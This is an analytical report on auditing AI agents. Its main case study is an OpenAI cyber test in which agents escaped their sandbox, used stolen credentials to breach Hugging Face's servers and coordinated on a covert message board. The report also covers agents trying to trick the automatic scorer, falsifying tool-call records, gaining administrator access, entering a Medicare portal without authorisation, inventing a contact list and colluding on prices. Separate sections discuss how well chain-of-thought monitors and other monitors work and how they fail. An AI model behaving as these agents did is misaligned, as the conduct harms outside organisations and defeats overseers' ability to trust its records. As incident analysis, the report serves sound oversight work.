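The clock comparison in step 3 can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the retailer logs a refund request at 14:03:10 and the provider logs the same request at 14:01:40. If delivery took almost no time, the retailer's clock is 90 seconds ahead. If the retailer also recorded a stop order at 14:03:00 and the provider recorded the payment at 14:02:00, the payment seems to have come first. Correcting the stop order's time to 14:01:30 puts it 30 seconds before the payment.

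### Three investigations of one intrusion

In the OpenAI test, called ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do, and ran the agents in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Some agents got out and found other people's login credentials exposed online. They used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to reach Hugging Face's production servers.

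Hugging Face published a first account on 16 July and a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August, as did a report from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices.

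| Investigator | Records | What they were most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs and some of the agents' logs, recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base | Finding the affected servers and exposed credentials |
| OpenAI | Monitoring alerts, transcripts of agent runs, storage from an internal service the agents misused, and files from an outside account | Identifying the test and the models |
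| METR and Redwood Research | 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Counting the agents and working out how they cooperated |

The METR and Redwood team had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. It could request data, but OpenAI decided what to supply. The team first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that used the message board but did not join the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, some of which were in the first set, and the team expanded and revised its report.

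### Who noticed first and how long attribution took

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security signals, connected several of them. But OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave inside OpenAI's own network weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
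| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and preserves its storage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11 July | Agents obtain data from a Hugging Face server and later run commands on one |
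| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect their investigations |

OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. Attribution had come nine days after the agents first accessed a Hugging Face server and four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

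The connection came from the stolen credentials. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and they contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a similar account based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

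The two companies had no shared trace identifier, because the agents were not making ordinary calls that would pass one along. Credentials linked their records instead, but only after the companies discussed those credentials with each other. OpenAI could probably have made the connection on 16 July by searching its test records for Hugging Face, since the agents discussed the company at length on their message board.

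Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier warnings, and the records support this. On 27 June the responders correctly found that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator access to that service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.

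OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion, but it made that judgement when it already knew what to look for.

### Checking the 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's first account mentions a "full attacker action log" with more than 17,000 events. The summary of the later timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, limits its count to actions "that we were able to recover", about 17,600 in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face had retrieved only some of the agents' logs from the outside machine, so 17,600 is a minimum, and the published accounts don't show how many actions are missing.

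The figure also covers more than the attack on Hugging Face's own servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day:

3,779 + 1,135 + 7,677 + 3,892 + 1,130 = 17,613

The first two numbers are for 9 and 10 July. OpenAI dates the first release of data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so at least 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, took place before the agents got in, while they were setting up their base and exploring. This fits Hugging Face's statement in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quoted by skybrian, that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

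Reading all the actions by hand, at one a minute, would take:

17,600 minutes ÷ 60 = 293 hours, or about 12 days without a break

One person working eight-hour days would need more than seven working weeks to read the recovered actions. The agent took them over about four and a half days, at an average of 2.7 a minute, so someone who began reading when the first action occurred would have fallen steadily further behind. Most of the actions also achieved nothing, and the reader would not know in advance which ones mattered.

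Hugging Face used language models for this work and says they did in hours what usually takes days. The hosted models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's copy of an attack from a real one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar blocks at OpenAI until the company switched them off. An organisation that expects to use a model this way should therefore test it beforehand on old attack logs.

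The agents' transcripts were far longer than Hugging Face's list, and many contained several million tokens. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts had contained only one million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would have needed more than eight years to read them all.

### Counting the agents and matching the clocks

Hugging Face's timeline mostly refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one. That is a natural reading of its evidence, because much of the activity came through a single outside machine. Wijk and colleagues, who could examine the agents' side, counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

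The board contained 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files, and a single file could take up hundreds or thousands of entries. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated the agents' communication by a factor of about 17.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team estimated these and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times. Its results agree well with OpenAI's timeline; for example, the team dates the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials to about 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI gives 09:41. This agreement is reassuring, but the team's timeline is only partly independent because the team took some technical details from the two companies' timelines.

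The two reports agree less on what the agent found at that moment. OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. An investigator would have to check the original entry, because the difference affects how many account holders need a warning.

The team tested whether its transcripts were complete by randomly choosing 100 messages from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but that because of gaps in the transcripts they could see only a little over 90%. With a sample of 100, the second figure could be off by about six percentage points either way.

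### Testing explanations for the attack

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. An agent that wants solutions should stop looking once it has one. But on 9 July, before the attack began, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, and they continued because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

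This favours the second explanation for many of the agents, though some may still have been looking for solutions. The agents' belief was wrong, because OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered that belief from its own logs, which recorded the agents' commands but not their discussions. Recorded reasoning has limits as evidence of motive too, but here the sequence of events supports the same explanation.

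Another explanation is that broken tasks pushed the agents into looking for ways to cheat. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were not solved by any model. If agents had been equally likely to discuss any task, these unsolved tasks would have made up roughly 22% of those discussed on the message board, but they made up 93%. This is strong evidence that unsolved tasks led agents to the board, though some of those tasks may have been very difficult rather than broken. It doesn't explain why agents facing such tasks attacked another company instead of giving up. OpenAI attributes this partly to training that rewarded persistence and cooperation, which the METR and Redwood team did not examine.

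### What the investigators could not establish

The records may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified tool calls, so that the transcript recorded one command while another ran. All the cases they noticed were small experiments, but they say they could have missed more skilful ones.

OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the outside team received, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. An investigator should therefore look for confirmation of important commands on the machine that ran them.

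The outside team also left these points open:

- Agents had gained administrator access to the service behind the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The team thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages but cannot rule it out.
- Many agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. The team suspects that some outside process ended them but could not identify it.
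- OpenAI started the internal service afresh on 6 July, which cleared the earlier message board. The team saw only one transcript from before that date.
- Agents may have used the same board to attack other targets. This question was outside the team's remit.

The team's heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts was a weakness. This model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. These problems probably affected the totals less than the descriptions of what agents intended, because the team could check a count against a second dataset.

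OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting decisions. A commenter on the report's post on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

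That criticism of the scope is fair, but an investigation on OpenAI's terms was far more informative than none. METR itself had proposed a broader inquiry that would trace misbehaviour to a model's training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

Public accounts also change as evidence comes in. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that this is not a failure as long as each correction is dated. For example, Hugging Face first described its log as "full" and later as covering the actions it could recover. Both versions remain available, and readers can see which is newer.

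### The Medicare portal and 84 days

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had been researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records.

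The delays appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's statement and several newspapers. Services Australia runs the portal.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access on 18 June to its discovery by OpenAI in mid-August | About 58 days |
| From the discovery to OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September | About 26 days |
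| From the email to Services Australia's report to the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September | 5 days |
| From the email to Services Australia's first request to OpenAI for details on 22 September | 12 days |

The first two intervals add up to the 84 days between the access and the notice. Each has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

OpenAI had recorded enough to find the access two months later, so missing records were not its main problem. If it had deleted the relevant logs after 30 days, the review in August might have found nothing. Less is known about the government's records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the access. Those systems may not have logged it, or nobody may have checked the logs.

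For the first 58 days, OpenAI missed the access because it did not look for it. It found the access only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review earlier training and test runs. A regular search for agents contacting outside systems might have found the access in June, but better logging would not have helped.

OpenAI failed to tell the agency for the next 26 days. It says it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. When it did write, it used a public inbox that staff checked once a day. A short warning in August, with the date and the address of the affected page, would have let the agency save its own logs while OpenAI continued investigating.

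The Hugging Face case went better at this last stage. OpenAI told the company on the day the two investigations connected, and told the public a day later. OpenAI had less choice about timing because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was looking for the culprit. The Australian government did not know there was anything to look for, so it depended entirely on OpenAI to tell it.

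### How far the two cases generalise

Neither case provides much evidence about how often business agents break into other companies' systems. For ExploitGym, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, let some of them work for days, gave them hacking tasks and removed safeguards that its customers normally have. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was behind most of the attack.

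OpenAI reports that, in the same test, its usual coding harness and instructions reduced attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. It calls these experiments preliminary, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. The result is also less relevant to an agent with a homemade harness, which may lack those instructions.

The problems with records are more likely to affect business agents too. At OpenAI, many test runs shared one credential for the internal service. A payment key shared by several of a retailer's programs has the same weakness. The records of a business agent's actions are also often split between two companies.

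Ordinary deployments can produce too much text for an investigator to read, too. At 300 tokens a minute, a person would need about 83 minutes to read the 25,000 tokens of one refund run, and about 23 days without a break to read the retailer's 400 runs from a single day. If a fault affects many customers, the investigator will need software to choose which runs to read and a random sample to check what the software left out.

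A company can rehearse most of this before anything goes wrong. It can pick a harmless test payment from 60 days ago, give an investigator only the provider's reference number, and measure how long she takes to find the run, the approval and the model's context. The exercise should also include messaging the provider's security contact and recording when someone answers.

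## What complete records still leave unseen

Suppose every refund passes the retailer's policy gate, the trace has no gaps, a witness holds the log's fingerprints, and the payment provider's statement matches the retailer's records. An auditor can then establish what the agent did, under which rule and with whose approval. She may still not know why the model proposed an action, what many agents did in combination, or which of several thousand runs she should read. People outside the company may not see any of these records.

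### Why the model proposed the refund

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply. In the refund run, the model might write that the water tank arrived cracked and that the customer paid €240. This text is another output of the model, though an auditor could easily mistake it for the explanation for the refund. The customer may also have threatened to post a bad review, and the threat may have influenced the model without appearing in its written reasoning.

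Reid and colleagues consider it well established that a model's written reasoning isn't always faithful, meaning the strategy it writes down can differ from the one it acts on. They still count the text among the best available tools for understanding a decision, because the model uses it as working space. Some tasks are too hard for the model to solve without writing down certain steps. Working out a partial refund across several discounts may be one of them. The written reasons are weaker evidence when the model probably didn't need to write any steps down, as when it decides to refund a broken coffee machine.

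OpenAI has tested how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. According to the marketing blog Winsome Marketing, the study used 13 evaluations and found that models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and that reading their reasoning worked much better than watching their actions alone. A blog's summary is weak evidence for the size of that advantage, but Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has also said such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour.

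Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described the practice as valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. The model reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that repeats some internal computation without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

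Reid and colleagues point out that models reason in readable language largely because they learned from human texts, and that training them to perform better as agents may favour more efficient notation. An auditor who relies on written reasoning therefore has to retest it whenever the model changes. A standard would help because a single developer has little reason to hold back from such training.

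If the harness stored the full context, she can run a better test by repeating the third model call many times with the threat in the customer's message and many times with it removed. She needs many calls because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose the model proposes a full refund in 46 of 50 calls with the threat and in 20 of 50 without it. The threat then clearly influenced the model, whatever its reasoning contained. The test requires the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn, and it covers only influences that someone thought to test.

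For many rules, the reason for an action doesn't matter. A refund complies with the €200 rule if the amount and the approval are right, and the auditor can check both. Human employees also give inaccurate accounts of their decisions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents' actions are in some ways easier to read than people's, because developers can make agents record their activity automatically.

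That reply is strong for the refund but weak where a rule concerns the grounds for a decision. Suppose the agent rejects claims from one district far more often than claims from others, and writes each time that the customer's photo was unclear. A single trace would look fine, so the auditor has to compare hundreds of claims, including the photos, to see the pattern.

### Acceptable traces with an unacceptable result

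*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff. Bias may become apparent only when someone examines hiring across many companies. One company can at least search all its own traces, but this becomes harder when several agents affect one another, and harder still when they belong to different companies.

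Reid and colleagues give an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, which ran on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The agents then treated the file as evidence that the list existed and searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. Creating a file and looking for one are both harmless, but someone with all four traces in order could have found the mistake, because one agent made the false statement first.

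Prices can rise without any such mistake. Suppose the retailer and two competitors sell the same coffee machine on an online marketplace, and each uses an agent to set its price. Whenever one agent cuts the price from €240 to €230, the other two match it within minutes, and all three companies earn less. When one tries €250, the others follow. After some weeks, all three charge €280. Each agent read public prices and chose a price within its company's limits, and the agents never messaged each other. All three traces would pass an audit, even though customers now pay €40 more.

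Economists call this tacit collusion. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software. That software did not use language models. The evidence on language model agents comes from simulations, which can show that these agents can reach high prices together but not how often they do in real markets.

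Better records help when part of a trace is missing or when the decisive step is hard to find in a long trace. In the coffee machine example, there may be no decisive step. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for cases like this, where many individually reasonable actions together produce a harm that an investigator can attribute only to the whole group of agents.

The marketplace operator has everyone's prices, so it is better able than the sellers to look for synchronised changes. It can pause automatic pricing when it finds them. Reid and colleagues recommend that the marketplace's rules require sellers to share monitoring data, since a company that profits from high prices has little reason to investigate them. They also recommend testing the agents together, because agents that pass separate tests can still fail as a group. No seller can run these joint tests alone,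 because it doesn't have its competitors' agents.

Many businesses don't face this problem yet. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and other companies, and found that few deliberately connected their agents to each other. Customer-facing agents mostly had narrow jobs, and often only one was active at a time. Such a company can detect most group effects by adding up its own runs.

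This can change without any decision by the company, because customers have begun to use agents too. Suppose 300 shopping assistants each claim €190 for a damaged delivery on the same day. Each refund complies with the €200 rule, but together they cost the retailer €57,000. A daily limit would stop most of the payments. But the retailer can't tell from its records whether the assistants copied a trick from one another or the goods were really damaged, for example when a lorry overturned.

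### How many runs someone would have to read

Suppose a fault sends the refund to the wrong card in one run out of 1,000. An auditor reads a random sample of n runs. The probability that the sample contains no faulty run is 0.999ⁿ, so a 95% chance of finding at least one requires:

1 − 0.999ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 runs

The retailer's agent takes seven and a half days to produce about 3,000 runs. Reading the full text of one run takes 83 minutes, so one person would need about 4,150 hours, or more than two years of work, to read them all.

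The calculation also assumes that she recognises the fault whenever she sees it. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, human readers flagged only 37% of altered records. At that rate, she would need a sample of about 8,100 runs. Even if she reads 2,995 runs without missing a fault and finds none, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault affects fewer than one run in 1,000. At 400 runs a day, that could still mean almost 146 faulty runs a year.

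For a fault that occurs in one run out of 100,000, the sample would have to contain about 300,000 runs, which the retailer would need more than two years to produce. Random samples are good for estimating how often common faults occur, but they will seldom include a rare, serious one. The retailer does better to check every refund that is above €200 or has no matching complaint, and to take a random sample of the rest.

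Software can read every run, but a small error rate produces a great many errors. Take a larger company whose agents make 400,000 tool calls a day, and a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls:

400,000 × 0.01 = 4,000 false alarms a day

At two minutes each, checking the alarms takes 133 hours, a full day's work for 17 people. If 40 of the day's calls are harmful and the monitor catches 36 of them, fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. A person who has just dismissed 100 false alarms may well dismiss a genuine one too.

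False alarms are more likely in longer runs. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, about 4% of harmless refund runs with four tool calls will trigger at least one false alarm. For coding runs with 200 calls, the share is 87%. A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor's false-alarm rate is per call or per run.

Reviewers' measured error rates differ widely. At the rates Dai and colleagues found, Claude Sonnet 5 would miss about half of the altered records and raise 20 false alarms a day on the retailer's 400 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro would miss only 15% but raise 168 false alarms. These models were looking for false entries, so the rates may differ for a model looking for harmful actions in an accurate record.

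The researchers' program for comparing two logs did much better and raised no false alarms in its strictest test, but that test included only 84 unaltered records. A program that wrongly flags 3.5% of unaltered records would still raise no false alarms in a test of that size about one time in 20, and it would produce 14 false alarms a day at the retailer.

OpenAI now automatically monitors all of Astra's tool use in its customer products, which it says takes significant computing power. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better behaviour, which is plausible, but there would also be fewer flags if the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. Readers therefore need to know what share of real cases the monitor catches for each model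 to interpret the count.

A second model could review the first one's alarms. If it correctly rejected 90% of the 4,000 false ones, people would still have to check the other 400 each day. But it would probably also reject some genuine alarms, and the two models may make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

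The best way to deal with the shortage of reviewers' attention is to have ordinary code compare refunds, approvals and the provider's statement. For cases that still need a person, Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's load and pausing less important agents when the queue exceeds that cap.

They also suggest planting known faults, like the fake refund requests that test supervisors. If reviewers find 90 of 100 planted faults, they probably catch between 83% and 94% of all faults of that kind. Someone had to think of those faults to plant them, so reviewers may do worse with a kind that nobody expected.

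### What outsiders can see

A customer whose claim the agent rejected can't read the trace unless the retailer shows it to her. Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 that governing agents requires visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The company that runs an agent can by default see all its inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests it receives. Everyone else depends on what these companies choose or are legally required to share.

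Chan and colleagues proposed three remedies, which by now are familiar parts of agent systems: identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Less of the debate since then has concerned their proposal for access, which would vary both the detail of the records and their number. An outsider would get the minimum that a legitimate purpose requires. For the refund agent, it could work like this:

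| Who asks | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| A researcher who studies how often agents reject valid claims | Totals, without any individual runs |
| A regulator who suspects bias between districts | Records without names, through searches that someone has approved |
| A court that has to decide one customer's dispute | The full record of her run, on request and with a stated reason |

More access isn't always better, because the log of an agent that runs someone's errands can reveal much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or operators could use such records for surveillance. They point out that a company can monitor an agent's activity in real time without storing it, which protects privacy but leaves nothing to audit later.

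The proposal also depends on a company that operates the agent and can hand over its logs. Someone who downloads a model and runs an agent on her own computer has no such company and may keep no log herself. Companies that rent out computing power could notice very large deployments of this kind, but small ones would look like any other program.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best overview of what developers of commercial agents disclose. It covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, with 45 fields of information for each, eight of them about safety. The Index's website still listed this edition as current in June 2026.

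| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety fields without any public information | 135 of 240 |
| Agents without published results of internal safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| Agents without information on testing by third parties | 23 of 30 |
| Agents with a safety document about the agent itself, beyond its model | 4 of 30 |
| Agents that show users detailed actions and visible reasoning | 10 of 30 |
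| Agents with no usage monitoring for users, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 of 30 |

The few safety documents matter because testing the model alone doesn't cover the tools, permissions or harness. A buyer who reads only the model's documentation can learn how the model answers dangerous questions, but not whether the agent asks for approval before spending money.

The researchers used only public information. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their findings, and only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments. Their "none found" therefore doesn't mean that a company ran no tests. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as withholding the evidence, which may be true of some, but the data don't show whether a developer is hiding results or has none.

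Agents for businesses had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. A company that buys such an agent may get more information under its contract, which the index would not count. But the supplier and the buyer can each lack information. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot can't foresee every use of its agent builder, while the business that sets up the agent can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

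A2A lets agents keep their plans and tools private. Xiong and colleagues therefore conclude that companies will need more detailed monitoring data and audit trails than the protocol guarantees, and will have to ask for these in their contracts.

Outsiders can also collect their own evidence. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents to sign its web requests cryptographically. A website that receives a signed request can check and keep the signature, and its operator can later show where the request came from without OpenAI's permission. But six of the agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, so a website's operator might not know the site had dealt with an agent.

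Signatures cover only what passes between two companies. To find out what happened inside one, an outsider needs a legal right to the records or the operator's cooperation. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident depended on such cooperation. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be necessary. That conclusion is fair, given how few companies answered the researchers' questions.

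### When an audit comes too late

There is a good case that firm boundaries and good records are enough for most business uses. Companies have always employed people whose thoughts they couldn't read, and they manage this by limiting what each person may do, separating duties and checking the books. Reid and colleagues think organisations can extend much of this to agents without inventing anything new. Xiong and colleagues similarly consider MCP tools easiest to defend in business use when the company running the agent adds its own explicit controls.

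The comparison with employees fails in several ways. An agent can act faster than anyone can step in, and Chan and colleagues warn that the agent may take several consequential actions before a person notices the first. A flaw in an agent also appears in every copy, while a flaw in an employee's judgement is usually confined to that employee. Employees may behave better when they expect an audit. Fines and dismissal don't deter an agent, so an audit reduces future harm only if someone uses the findings to change the system.

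How much this matters depends on whether the retailer can undo the action. Suppose one refund run in 1,000 pays €60 too much. A weekly comparison with the provider's statement would find about three such payments, and the total loss would be under €200. The retailer can recover the money or absorb the loss, then fix the fault. Now suppose the same fault sends one customer's address to another. The weekly audit would find the three cases just as reliably, but the retailer can't undo the disclosure, and one of the three customers may be hiding from a violent former partner.

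| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | What protects people most |
|---|---|---|
| Refund €240 to the original card | Usually, or it can bear the loss | Spending limits and a prompt comparison with the provider's statement |
| Change a price | Yes for future sales, with more effort for past ones | Checks on all prices together |
| Email personal data to the wrong person | No | A check before sending |
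| Erase customer records | Only from a backup | No permission to erase, or a person's approval |

The case for boundaries and records is stronger for actions that the retailer can reverse or pay for, because requiring someone to understand every decision in advance would cost more than the occasional mistake. The critics are right about irreversible actions, because even a perfect record of the harm comes too late to prevent it. Reid and colleagues recommend human review before highly consequential actions and accept that this makes the system slower.

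An action can also become irreversible with time. Once a commitment has reached another organisation, the sender can't withdraw it alone, and Reid and colleagues note that disputes then move at human or legal speed. They suggest a waiting period before transactions become final. The retailer could likewise hold the agent's emails for ten minutes and keep deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, but these delays are useful only if the actions are checked in that time.

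Prevention is also limited, because engineers can only block failures they anticipate. A careful engineer can list most of what could go wrong with the refund agent's four tools, but nobody can do the same for an agent with a shell and a broad task. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe in advance. Until someone can predict what an agent with a shell and a broad task will do, it is safer to give it no credentials for irreversible actions.
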